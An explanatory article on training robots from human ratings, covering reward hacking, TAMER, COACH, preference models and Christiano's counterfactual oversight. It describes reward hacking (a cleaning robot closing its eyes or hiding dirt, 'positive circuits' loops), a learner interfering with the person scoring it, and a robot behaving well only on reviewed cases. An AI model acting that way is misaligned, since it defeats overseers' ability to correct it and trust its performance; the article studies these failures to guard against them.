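# Training robots on a human overseer's judgments

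## What does it mean to train a robot on a person's judgments?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Usually an engineer writes the formula that produces the number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the number comes instead from the judgments of a person who watches what the system does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers were already training systems directly on human rewards in 2001, and that two groups independently introduced learning from people's comparisons in 2011. Most people have met the method through chatbots, whose makers use it to shape the answers of large language models, but roboticists use it too. *A Scoping Review and Experimental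 Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes work on mobile robots that cross people's paths, industrial arms, and robots for care and disaster response.

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building collects parcels from the mail room, rides the lifts, leaves each parcel at a desk and returns to its dock. A person, the overseer, watches it on a screen and rates what it does.

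The *state* is the information the robot has when it must decide, including its position, its battery charge, what its cameras show and which parcels remain. An *action* is whatever the designers let the algorithm choose. Actions can be as fine as setting the voltage on a wheel motor or as coarse as "wait for the next lift", and a person can judge coarse actions far more easily. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Formally, it gives every available action a probability, so the robot may wait for the lift nine times in ten and try the ramp otherwise. The *reward* is the single number the robot receives after an action. An *episode* is one self-contained run of decisions, here one delivery round, after which the robot starts again from its dock.

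A reinforcement learning algorithm does not simply look for the action with the best next reward. It looks for the policy with the highest expected sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the one following, and so on to the end of the episode. The symbol γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

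Suppose the battery is low and one parcel is left. If the robot delivers at once, it gets a reward of 1, then runs flat in a corridor and gets −3. If it charges first, it gets 0, then 1 for the delivery. With γ = 0.9, delivering at once is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7 and charging first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot charges. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot delivers at once because 1 is more than 0. The two choices tie at γ = 0.25. An overseer could still get sensible behaviour from a robot with γ = 0, but only by looking ahead for the robot and giving a low reward to the decision to set off.

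### Programming, demonstrating, rating

The algorithm takes the rewards as given, so someone has to decide where they come from. An engineer might write a formula that adds 1 for each parcel that reaches the right desk and subtracts a little for every minute and a lot for every collision. Such a formula takes almost no computation to apply and always scores the same results the same way. Few methods work better when a sensor can measure success.

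Because the formula leaves so much out, the robot may park across a fire door, follow people closely enough to unnerve them, or interrupt a meeting to deliver a box of pens, all without lowering its score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute part of the difficulty to the user having only an implicit understanding of the task. Office staff can recognize a rude delivery but could not write down the rule it breaks. The formula must also work from what the robot can sense. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it was unclear how to compute success from sensor readings.

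Gaps of this kind lead to *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. The standard example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because the designer noticed that cleaner offices use more of it, it can pour the bleach down the drain. In all three cases the algorithm is working correctly, since the behaviour does earn reward under the formula it was given.

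Amodei and colleagues thought these failures had more general causes than a designer's poorly written formula. A robot sees only part of the office, so its reward can only measure part of the task. And a measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once an algorithm optimises heavily for the measure, an effect that economists call Goodhart's law. Because success is rare, engineers add smaller rewards for progress towards it, but this often makes the problem worse. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that these rewards tend to reinforce behaviour that merely accompanies success. For example, a delivery robot that earns a small reward for every metre it moves towards a desk, and loses nothing for moving away, can keep earning rewards by rolling back and forth.

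A person can instead show the robot what to do by driving it around the building by remote control. Either the robot learns to copy the driver (*imitation learning*), or an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the driving (*inverse reinforcement learning*). The robot can learn about doors, lifts and corridors from one good round, whereas a rating alone would only show that the round went well. Demonstrations are often the quickest way to get a robot started on a new task.

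Demonstrations also have limits, and Kaufmann and colleagues list several. Different reward functions can explain the same demonstration, so the learner may infer the wrong one. The learner also struggles to do better than its demonstrator. And people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A courier in a hurry might squeeze into a full lift but not want a sixty-kilogram robot to do the same. Good demonstrations can also be hard to get. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) mentions robots that are hard for people to operate and tasks for which skilled experts are scarce. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe a further weakness of pure copying. A small error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has nothing to copy,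 so it makes a larger error.

Rating a robot takes less skill than programming it or steering it through a crowded lobby. The delivery robot's overseer only needs to recognise a good delivery. Zhang and colleagues compare the overseer to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can tell the athlete what went wrong. The overseer also judges the robot's own behaviour, including odd things that no courier would have demonstrated, and the robot can in principle become better at the job than the person who rates it.

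So rating has the advantage when people can recognise good behaviour but can neither define it nor produce it. It loses much of that advantage when a sensor can measure success, or when nobody can tell by watching whether the robot did well. A person also can't score millions of actions overnight, as a formula can, so most current systems train a reward model, a learned predictor of the overseer's ratings, to do most of the scoring. In practice, engineers combine the methods. Coroiu and colleagues describe demonstrations as a quick way to teach a new task and human feedback as a way to refine it, for instance when a robot must adapt to how safe its co-workers feel around it.

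### What the overseer judges, and how

The instruction "rate the robot" doesn't specify, among other things, whether to judge the outcome or the action. Suppose the robot takes a blind corner at full speed, nobody happens to be there, and the parcel arrives ten seconds early. An overseer who judges the outcome would rate the delivery well, while one who judges the action would rate it badly, because the robot avoided a collision only by luck. The ratings would be reversed if the robot sensibly waited for a crowd to clear and arrived just after the recipient had gone home.

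Judging outcomes is easier in one respect, since the overseer only has to look at what happened and need not predict it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, discussed this in *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. If an AI designs a building, people can wait to see whether it serves their needs and whether it collapses before they score the design. The mathematics allows a long wait, but the longer people wait, the more likely it is that a high-scoring plan has interfered with the person scoring it. Christiano suggested splitting the judgment, so that the overseer decides early whether a plan is safe and, if it is, takes as long as necessary to find out whether it works. This helps only if the overseer can recognise danger in advance, which is easy enough for a robot at a blind corner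 but may not be for a complicated plan.

The overseer can judge an action by giving it a number, say from −1 to 1, or by picking the better of two options. A score such as 0.4 is hard to interpret because, as the Arbital essay explains, it contains a hidden comparison with an unspecified alternative. Waiting for the next lift might deserve 0.8 if the only other option was to barge into this one, and 0.2 if an empty lift stood open across the hall. Asking the overseer to compare two options makes the alternative explicit. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

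When an overseer chooses between two options, the choice shows which one they prefer, but not by how much. They give the same answer, "the left one", whether the left option is a slightly smoother ride or narrowly avoids hitting a child. The answer also depends on which two options the overseer happens to see. And the algorithm still needs numbers, so somebody has to convert the feedback into a reward score whatever form it takes, as Coroiu and colleagues note.

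Since the rating becomes the reward, a robot can hack it. Christiano lists this problem first in *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, another of the Arbital essays. The robot has an incentive to find whatever scores highest, which may not be what is actually good. The gap between the two depends largely on how carefully the overseer rates. Amodei and colleagues contrast a rating of how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours with a quick check for visible dirt on the floor. The cleaning robot could pass the quick check by sweeping everything under a rug. The longer inspection would catch that, but no one can spend hours on every training example. Ratings can therefore cover things that a programmer forgot, such as the fire door and the interrupted meeting, only if the overseer notices them.

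### Christiano's problem

All this is a matter of engineering for a delivery robot, but Christiano was interested in what happens when the learner is very capable. He started from a more general question, which he called *The Steering Problem* and first wrote up in 2014. If programmers had human-level abilities to predict, plan and learn as ready-made components, could they build a program as helpful as an equally able person who is "well-motivated", meaning that the person is trying to make the user's project succeed? His example was an AI that runs an academic conference, and it meets the same difficulties as the delivery robot. Its owners could try to specify what makes a conference good, but the requirements are too many and too varied. The AI could imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than they did. It could also maximise the satisfaction that people report,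 but a thorough survey would add greatly to the cost, and a superficial one would produce a conference designed to score well on superficial surveys.

In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, also on Arbital, Christiano narrowed the question to whether anyone could use a good algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning to build an AI that is both safe and useful. He measures how good a learner is by its *regret* relative to a fixed policy X, which is the total reward X would have earned over all the episodes minus the total the learner earned. The learner is *competitive* with X if, for every sequence of episodes, its regret is small compared with the total reward. It is human-level if it is competitive with the behaviour of a particular human.

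If an experienced courier at the remote control would earn 8 points a round, and the robot earns 5 a round for its first hundred rounds and 8 from then on, the robot's regret is 300 points. That is more than a third of the courier's total after a hundred rounds, but less than half a percent after ten thousand. Regret thus measures how long training takes. Because it only takes reward into account, a learner can match the courier's score and still be useless or dangerous if the points reward the wrong things. Christiano wanted a way of choosing the points, and a method of supervision to go with it, that would make a learner with high reward helpful. In the essay on online learning, he sketched a method that trains the learner on an overseer's scores and lets the overseer ask the same learner sub-questions before scoring an answer.

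Christiano picked this case for two main reasons. First, it assumes very little, and he called it "almost a non-assumption". Any algorithm that performs well across many real-world environments could presumably also do well at episodic reinforcement learning, so anyone who can build powerful AI of any kind can probably build a strong reinforcement learner. Second, it looked especially hard. Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that pursues a goal effectively by means nobody can inspect, and most ideas for controlling AI work poorly on such behaviour. An agent trained this way might be very good at acquiring resources and influence, and Christiano wrote that no one knew how to build one that would eventually use them as its owners would like.

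The first reason shows that strong reinforcement learners will be available, but not that anyone will have to rely on them, since some other design might be just as capable and easier to control. Christiano conceded that reinforcement learning is not the only way to formalise an agent. But he pointed out that it was prominent in current practice, and that his definition included any search for a policy that scores well, even inside systems that people would not normally call reinforcement learning. He also thought it was probably justified to hope that people would learn to make AI useful before, or while, they learned to make it dangerous, but he did not want to depend on that hope when researchers could already start on the problem.

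Christiano said he made one apparently optimistic assumption, that the learner maximises its reward in each episode separately. A delivery robot that learns this way gains nothing by spoiling today's round to make tomorrow's ratings easier to earn. He thought the assumption reasonable because most existing algorithms either worked this way or needed only trivial changes to do so. The assumption does not rule out interference within a single round, while the overseer is still deciding on the score.

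## What does a rating tell the learning algorithm?

An overseer watches the delivery robot go back for a parcel it had left behind, and presses a button marked +1. The robot receives only the number, and what it should learn depends on what the overseer meant. Researchers have based algorithms on three interpretations of such a rating.

The rating may be a *reward*, one term in the discounted sum that the robot tries to maximize. It may be a *value*, an assessment of the action that already includes all its future consequences. Or it may be an *advantage*, a comparison between the action and what the robot currently tends to do in the same situation.

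In the notation of reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might pick, weighted by how often it picks them. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for the time it takes to turn round, then gains 5 for fetching the forgotten parcel, while driving home without it gains 0. With no discounting, turning round has a reward of −1 and a value of 4. If the robot currently turns round half the time, its average is 2, so turning round has an advantage of 2. If it always turns round, the advantage is 0. An honest overseer could therefore rate the same action −1, 4, 2 or 0, and an algorithm designed for one of these numbers can fail badly when it gets another.

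### TAMER: the rating as a full verdict

The best-known algorithm that treats ratings as values is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009) argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive overseer has already done the hardest part of reinforcement learning, working out which past actions deserve credit for a later success. The overseer sees the robot turn round, foresees the delivery, and rates the turn within a second or so. The rating is then a label on the action, and the algorithm only has to learn to predict labels from examples.

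TAMER needs a description of each possible action as a list of numbers, called *features*. For the delivery robot, these might include the distance to the dock after the action and whether a person is in the way. In its simplest form, TAMER predicts the rating by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. All weights start at 0, and the algorithm then repeats the following loop:

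1. Add up any ratings the overseer has given since the last time step, and call the total h.
2. If h is 0, leave the weights alone and go to step 4. The overseer may be looking away, or may have left because the robot already does what they want.
3. Otherwise, subtract the predicted rating of the last action from h to get the error. Change each weight by the error times the action's feature times a small step size.
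4. Look at the new state, predict the rating of every available action, and pick the action with the highest prediction.
5. Store the features of that action, carry it out, and wait for the next time step.

If the model predicted a rating of 0.2 and the overseer gave 1, the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of a feature whose value was 1 rises by 0.08, so the model will predict slightly higher ratings for similar actions.

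Step 4 contains no sum over future ratings. TAMER in effect uses a discount factor of 0, which would be foolish if the ratings were rewards but makes sense if each one already accounts for the future. The loop also includes no deliberate experimenting. Knox and Stone found that they could usually do without it, because an overseer who dislikes an action keeps rating it down until the robot predicts a higher rating for another action and tries that instead. This fails if the overseer doesn't know about the best action.

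People also take time to react, so if a robot acts several times a second, the rating for one action arrives during a later one. TAMER therefore spreads each rating over recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the overseer was responding to each. In one experiment, Knox and Stone assumed the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The algorithm multiplies each action's features by that action's share, adds the results, and corrects the weights as if the overseer had rated this blend.

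Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two computer tasks. In one, nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and the researchers counted only each person's third attempt. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone also tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the game's score, and it reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best programs in the literature cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. TAMER's agents never came near that, and most people stopped rating by the end of the fifth game because they did not think their agent could improve.

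The other task was mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top. Nineteen people trained agents on it for twenty episodes at a time. On average, their agents did better than a conventional learner tuned for fast early progress. They also beat one tuned for the full twenty episodes during the first five, then performed about level with it. The agents of the five worst overseers ended up somewhat behind the conventional learner. Being able to program made little difference, since the four people without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. In both tasks, ratings made early learning faster but did not improve the final level of performance.

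### Positive circuits

Nothing prevents an engineer from feeding the same ratings to an ordinary reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the robot is three steps from its dock, and the episode ends when it docks. The overseer gives +1 for each step towards the dock and −0.5 for each step away, which seems sensible enough. Driving straight to the dock is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97

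Stepping forward and back for ever is worth

1 − 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.99² − 0.5 × 0.99³ + … = (1 − 0.5 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

So the robot never docks, because docking ends the ratings and each trip forward and back brings a small net gain. With a discount factor of 0, the robot considers only the next rating. It prefers the +1 for stepping forward to the −0.5 for stepping back, so it steps forward three times and docks. Above a discount factor of about 0.82, a robot one step from the dock does better to turn back.

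*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) called this the "positive circuits" problem. The overseer in the example could avoid it by taking away at least as much for a step back as a step forward earns, or by giving the final step a rating of about 25, but few people would think to do either. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) looked at how 46 people had rated agents in Tetris and mountain car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive than negative reward.

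A reinforcement learner then trained on reward models learned from nineteen of these people in mountain car, at various discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all nineteen models produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99 eighteen of them did. These failing agents collected more predicted human reward per episode than the agents that reached the hilltop. This is reward hacking, although neither the overseers nor the learner had made what would normally count as a mistake.

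But those people had rated a short-sighted learner, and might have rated a long-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents live on a small grid, with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. People adapted, and at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward, but this often wasn't enough. Of the 42 reward models they created, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, including half of those from people who had mostly punished.

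Making every rating negative would remove the loops, but the learner would then try to end the task as soon as possible, even badly. If the stairs are closer than the dock, a robot that loses a point per step loses fewer points by throwing itself down the stairs than by docking. A better remedy is not to let the task end. When the robot docks, the algorithm treats the start of the next round as the next step and keeps counting. In the example above, a robot that docks again and again then earns 1 at every step, for a total of 100, and shuttling back and forth no longer gives a higher total.

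With this change, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 learned about as well as short-sighted ones. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path to the goal after training, nine of the nineteen successful agents trained at 0.99 found another way round, but none of those trained below 0.9 did. A long-sighted learner can pick up where the overseer wants it to go, while a short-sighted one learns only which move to make in each place.

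But the grid had just 30 squares, so the algorithm could recompute the value of every square about 40 times between moves. A robot in a real building can't do that, and most algorithms concentrate on states near the present one. When Knox and Stone tried a learner of this kind, it took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the learner that updated every square. They suspected that positive ratings were again the cause, because they make familiar places look better than places the learner hasn't evaluated yet. They advised using short-sighted learning in applications for now and continuing to work on the long-sighted kind. Short-sighted learning also appeals to some AI safety researchers, for other reasons.

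### COACH: the rating as a comparison

TAMER assumes that the rating an action deserves in a given situation depends little on the robot's recent behavior. But Knox and Stone suspected that people raise their standards as the robot improves, so they designed TAMER to keep updating. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

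Researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, people moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's behavior. In the first two episodes it either walked straight through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout path, or took the best path. In the third episode every dog took the roundabout path, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step. People who had seen the dog walk through green squares gave this step 9.8 on average. Those who had seen it take the roundabout path gave −18.3, and those who had seen it take the best path gave −10.8.

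People thus praised or punished the same step in the same place depending on what came before. Individual ratings varied widely, and the instructions told people in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have strengthened the effect. Still, neither a fixed reward nor a fixed verdict on the step explains why the ratings switched between positive and negative.

Advantage does explain it. A mediocre action has a positive advantage while the robot usually does something worse, and a negative one once it usually does something better. Even the best action's advantage shrinks to 0 as the robot adopts it, which fits earlier observations that people give fewer ratings as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues thought this way of teaching was both common and good. The overseer can praise each improvement, stop praising it when it has become a habit, and then concentrate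 on whatever still needs work.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), builds on *policy-gradient* methods. These don't predict rewards and then choose the best action. They describe the policy itself by a list of adjustable numbers, θ, and shift those numbers so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Normally a second part of the program, the critic, has to estimate the advantage. COACH leaves the critic out and uses the overseer's rating f in its place:

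change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move θ to raise that probability fastest. A positive f moves θ in that direction, and a negative f moves it the opposite way. The step size α controls how far θ moves. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the robot getting more ratings for the actions it takes more often.

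When the robot acts continuously, COACH applies each rating to what the robot was doing a fixed fraction of a second earlier. It also keeps a fading record of previous actions, called an *eligibility trace*, so that one rating can strengthen a whole sequence. The overseer can choose a trace that fades quickly to praise the last turn, or one that fades slowly to praise the whole approach to the dock.

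COACH's convergence guarantee requires the rating, on average, to equal Q(s, a) for the current policy, minus any amount that depends on the state alone. The advantage meets this condition because it is Q(s, a) minus V(s). When the condition holds, COACH converges to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better. An overseer who gives +1 for every improvement, large or small, does not meet the condition. To meet it exactly, the overseer would have to know the robot's policy, including how likely the robot was to act differently. In practice, people guess this from watching the robot.

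The difference between COACH and TAMER matters most when an overseer gives mild praise for something the robot already does well. If TAMER predicts a rating of 3 for waiting at a door and the overseer gives 1, the error is −2, and the robot becomes less inclined to wait. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning in a small wheeled robot. With COACH, any positive rating makes the action more likely. But COACH doesn't store a prediction of the overseer's rating, so an overseer who keeps scolding the robot out of habit will keep making a good action less likely.

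### Testing the algorithms on different kinds of rating

Since nobody knows which kind of rating a person will give, a useful algorithm should cope with several. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH sometimes fails to do this because it never applies the discount factor, and so treats later rewards as if they counted in full. In one of their examples, going right gives a reward of about 10 at once, while going left gives about 14 in total, most of it later. Left is better only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.6, but COACH would go left whatever the discount factor is.

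Their version, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ and doesn't let the record of earlier actions fade. They compared it with TAMER and *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) by adding each reward to the discounted value of the next state. The task was to cross a ten-by-ten grid. They ran each algorithm for 150 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs.

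| What the rating reports | E-COACH | Q-learning | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate reward of the step | Succeeded | Succeeded | Did poorly |
| Whether the action is the one the overseer wants (1 or 0) | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| The advantage over the current policy | Succeeded | Succeeded | Had difficulty |

TAMER's failure with immediate rewards is unsurprising, since it maximizes only the next rating. The evidence on how well it learns from advantages is mixed. Shah and colleagues noted that TAMER had done well in other experiments, and they argued that it should work if its model can keep up with the changing ratings. Q-learning worked with advantages, but they couldn't prove that it always would.

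These results make long-sighted learning look safer than Knox and Stone found it to be, for two reasons. First, the ratings came from formulas rather than people, so they were perfectly consistent. Second, the proof for ratings of 1 and 0 assumes that the 1s continue forever as long as the robot acts correctly, so it does not cover a task where the ratings stop at the goal. In the docking example, if a step back earned 0 instead of −0.5, going back and forth would be worth about 50, while docking would still be worth 2.97.

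### Comparisons raise the same question

Algorithms that learn from choices between two short clips usually assume, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in the two clips, the probability that the overseer prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

This is 50% when the sums are equal and approaches 100% as R₁ pulls ahead.

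Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the assumption that people prefer the clip with more reward ignores what happens after a clip ends. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash steers away and only scrapes the wall. The first clip contains more reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

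They proposed that people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. If Q* and V* are the values under the best possible policy, an action falls short by V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is 0 for a perfect action and positive for any other. They call the sum of these shortfalls over a clip its regret. This is narrower than the regret in Christiano's problem, which covers all of a learner's episodes. The overseer is reporting advantages relative to ideal behaviour, whereas in COACH they are relative to the robot's current behaviour.

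Suppose a robot can stay put for 0 points or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. Gambling is better, since it earns 0.5 points on average. If the win were 9 instead, gambling would average −0.5 and staying put would be better. An overseer who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks winning first, staying put second and losing last in both cases, so the algorithm can't learn from this ranking whether to gamble. An overseer who judges the decision prefers the gamble in the first case, even when it loses, and prefers staying put in the second.

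Learning from comparisons can also produce positive circuits. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. So if the true reward is −1 for every step until the robot docks, the comparisons fit a reward of +1 per step equally well, and a robot that learned +1 would avoid the dock. Knox and colleagues saw performance collapse this way in experiments where episodes could vary in length. They also proved that with unlimited comparisons based on regret, an algorithm can always recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

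They also collected comparisons from people who watched clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Regret predicted the choices better than the sum of rewards did, and led to policies closer to what people wanted. Yet algorithms that assume people add up rewards have worked well in practice. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers an explanation. If people judge by regret, such an algorithm learns approximately the advantage over ideal behaviour, even though its designers call it a reward. The exact advantage is never above 0, so repeating a loop of actions can't produce a positive total. Even so, the simplest and best way to use it is to pick the action with the highest prediction at each step, as TAMER does.

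Later work has removed the reward model altogether. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on *contrastive preference learning*, which treats comparisons as information about regret and uses them to adjust the policy directly.

The weak point is that, to judge whether an action was the best available, the overseer needs some idea of what every alternative would have led to. If the overseer wrongly thinks a corridor is a dead end, they will prefer the longer way round, and an algorithm with an accurate model of the building will infer that they like something about the longer route. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes a compromise between adding up rewards and measuring regret that requires the overseer to know less.

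Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, changed what regret is measured against. They argue that people who judge an unfinished piece of reasoning imagine how it will continue and what else the writer could have done. Their method therefore compares the best achievable result with the result if the model takes the step and then continues as it usually does, rather than as an ideal reasoner would. As in COACH, a judgment depends on the learner's present behaviour. The method improved results on mathematical problems and human preference data, though only for language models.

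Designers can tell people what their feedback should mean instead of guessing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes this approach to comparisons, and the approach also applies to single ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people praised good actions and ignored bad ones, while others punished bad actions and ignored good ones. Silence from the first group is mild criticism, and silence from the second is mild approval. In another experiment they describe, researchers changed what silence meant just by telling people how the agent would treat it, and the agent learned well only if its algorithm treated silence that way.

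## How can one person oversee more decisions than they can watch?

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. An overseer who spent ten seconds on each would need a hundred days to rate them all. The people who trained TAMER and COACH agents kept up by watching constantly and reacting within a second or so, which left them little time to think.

Christiano proposed that a person should judge a tiny random share of the decisions very carefully, and that the robot should act on a prediction of what the person would have said. He called this *counterfactual oversight*. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, it works as follows for each decision:

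1. The system flips a biased coin that lands heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
2. Whichever way the coin lands, a predictor estimates the verdict the overseer would give if consulted.
3. The robot acts on that predicted verdict.
4. If the coin landed heads, the overseer receives a record of the situation and judges it. The real verdict then becomes a training example for the predictor.

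The robot acts on the predicted verdict even when the coin lands heads and the case goes to the overseer, because the real verdict may arrive hours later. At ten decisions a second, the robot makes 864,000 decisions a day. If each has a 0.00001 chance of going to the overseer, the overseer gets about nine a day and can spend fifty minutes on each in a working day. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. An amateur can't judge a strong chess player's move at a glance, but may understand it after an afternoon of trying the alternatives.

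A machine's prediction of what a person would decide after long deliberation may therefore be better than the person's actual snap judgment. Christiano suggested testing this by recording some decisions, letting people deliberate on them at length, and checking whether the machine's prediction or a snap judgment came closer to what they concluded.

### Why the coin must be unpredictable

If the overseer only reviews deliveries made on weekday mornings, a robot that drives well in the mornings and badly at night will fit all its training data, and nothing will correct the night driving. The same can happen with any clue that separates reviewed decisions from the rest.

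If the robot can't predict the coin, the reviewed decisions are a fair sample of all its decisions. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* also has the system choose the cases for review after the robot has acted. The robot then can't distinguish the cases it trains on from the others, so if it behaves well on the training cases, it must behave well on the rest. Christiano doubted that anyone would need cryptographic random numbers for this. He wanted to know whether an almost perfectly robust version was practical, and thought it was.

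The guarantee is weak for rare mistakes, however. If the robot does something dangerous once an hour, day and night, each incident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of review, so the overseer would wait more than eleven years on average to see one. A thousand robots sharing one predictor would send such an incident for review about every four days, but they would send 8,640 cases a day in total.

An overseer can review fewer decisions if the system picks the most useful ones. Kumar describes Christiano's suggestion of sending evaluators the decisions where feedback would reduce uncertainty most, such as the first time a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert. But the reviewed decisions are then no longer a representative sample, and evaluators may never see a mistake that the system makes with complete confidence. A cautious designer would choose some decisions by uncertainty and others at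 random.

Christiano saw two limits on how rare reviews can become: the overseer has to stay in practice, and the predictor needs data. The first matters little if one person oversees a warehouse of thousands of machines. The second depends on the predictor. Given the instruction "please be careful with those boxes", one with a detailed model of people might correctly predict an objection to dropping them, without any reviewed example of a dropped box. A weaker predictor would need regular reviews of the job itself. Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* adds that reviews must be frequent for the system to adapt quickly to changing circumstances, and that the overseer must remain available and competent as long as the system runs.

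Dai (2019) pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a learner of this kind eventually adapts to a change but may behave very badly while adapting. Dai also wanted the prediction kept hidden until the person has given a verdict, because seeing it might sway the verdict.

### The reward model

Christiano and colleagues built a practical counterpart in 2017. In place of the predicted verdict they used a reward model, in their case a neural network that outputs a reward for what the agent observes and does. People never supply these numbers themselves. They only compare clips, while three processes run side by side:

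1. The policy acts, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell".
3. A training program adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The third process uses the formula from the previous section to turn the difference between the reward model's totals for the two clips into P, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first. The program chooses the reward model that makes the following loss as small as possible, added up over all comparisons:

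loss = −[μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)]

μ₁ is 1 if the person picked the first clip and 0 if they picked the second, and μ₂ is the reverse. Both are ½ if the person calls a tie. The program discards "can't tell" answers. If the totals are 2 and 1, P is 73%. The loss is then 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more.

Because people sometimes press the wrong key, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random. This keeps P between 5% and 95% and limits the loss from any one answer to about 3, no matter how far apart the totals are.

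To choose which pairs of clips to show people, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamplings of the data, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. The researchers told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. Following these instructions means comparing the sum of rewards within each clip, which is what the formula assumes, rather than judging the agent's decisions.

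### What a few hundred comparisons achieved

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward did slightly better than agents given that reward directly. The researchers thought the learned reward might be easier to learn from, because it gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on the ant task, where they were more useful. The instructions for that task had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results came from a single run per task.

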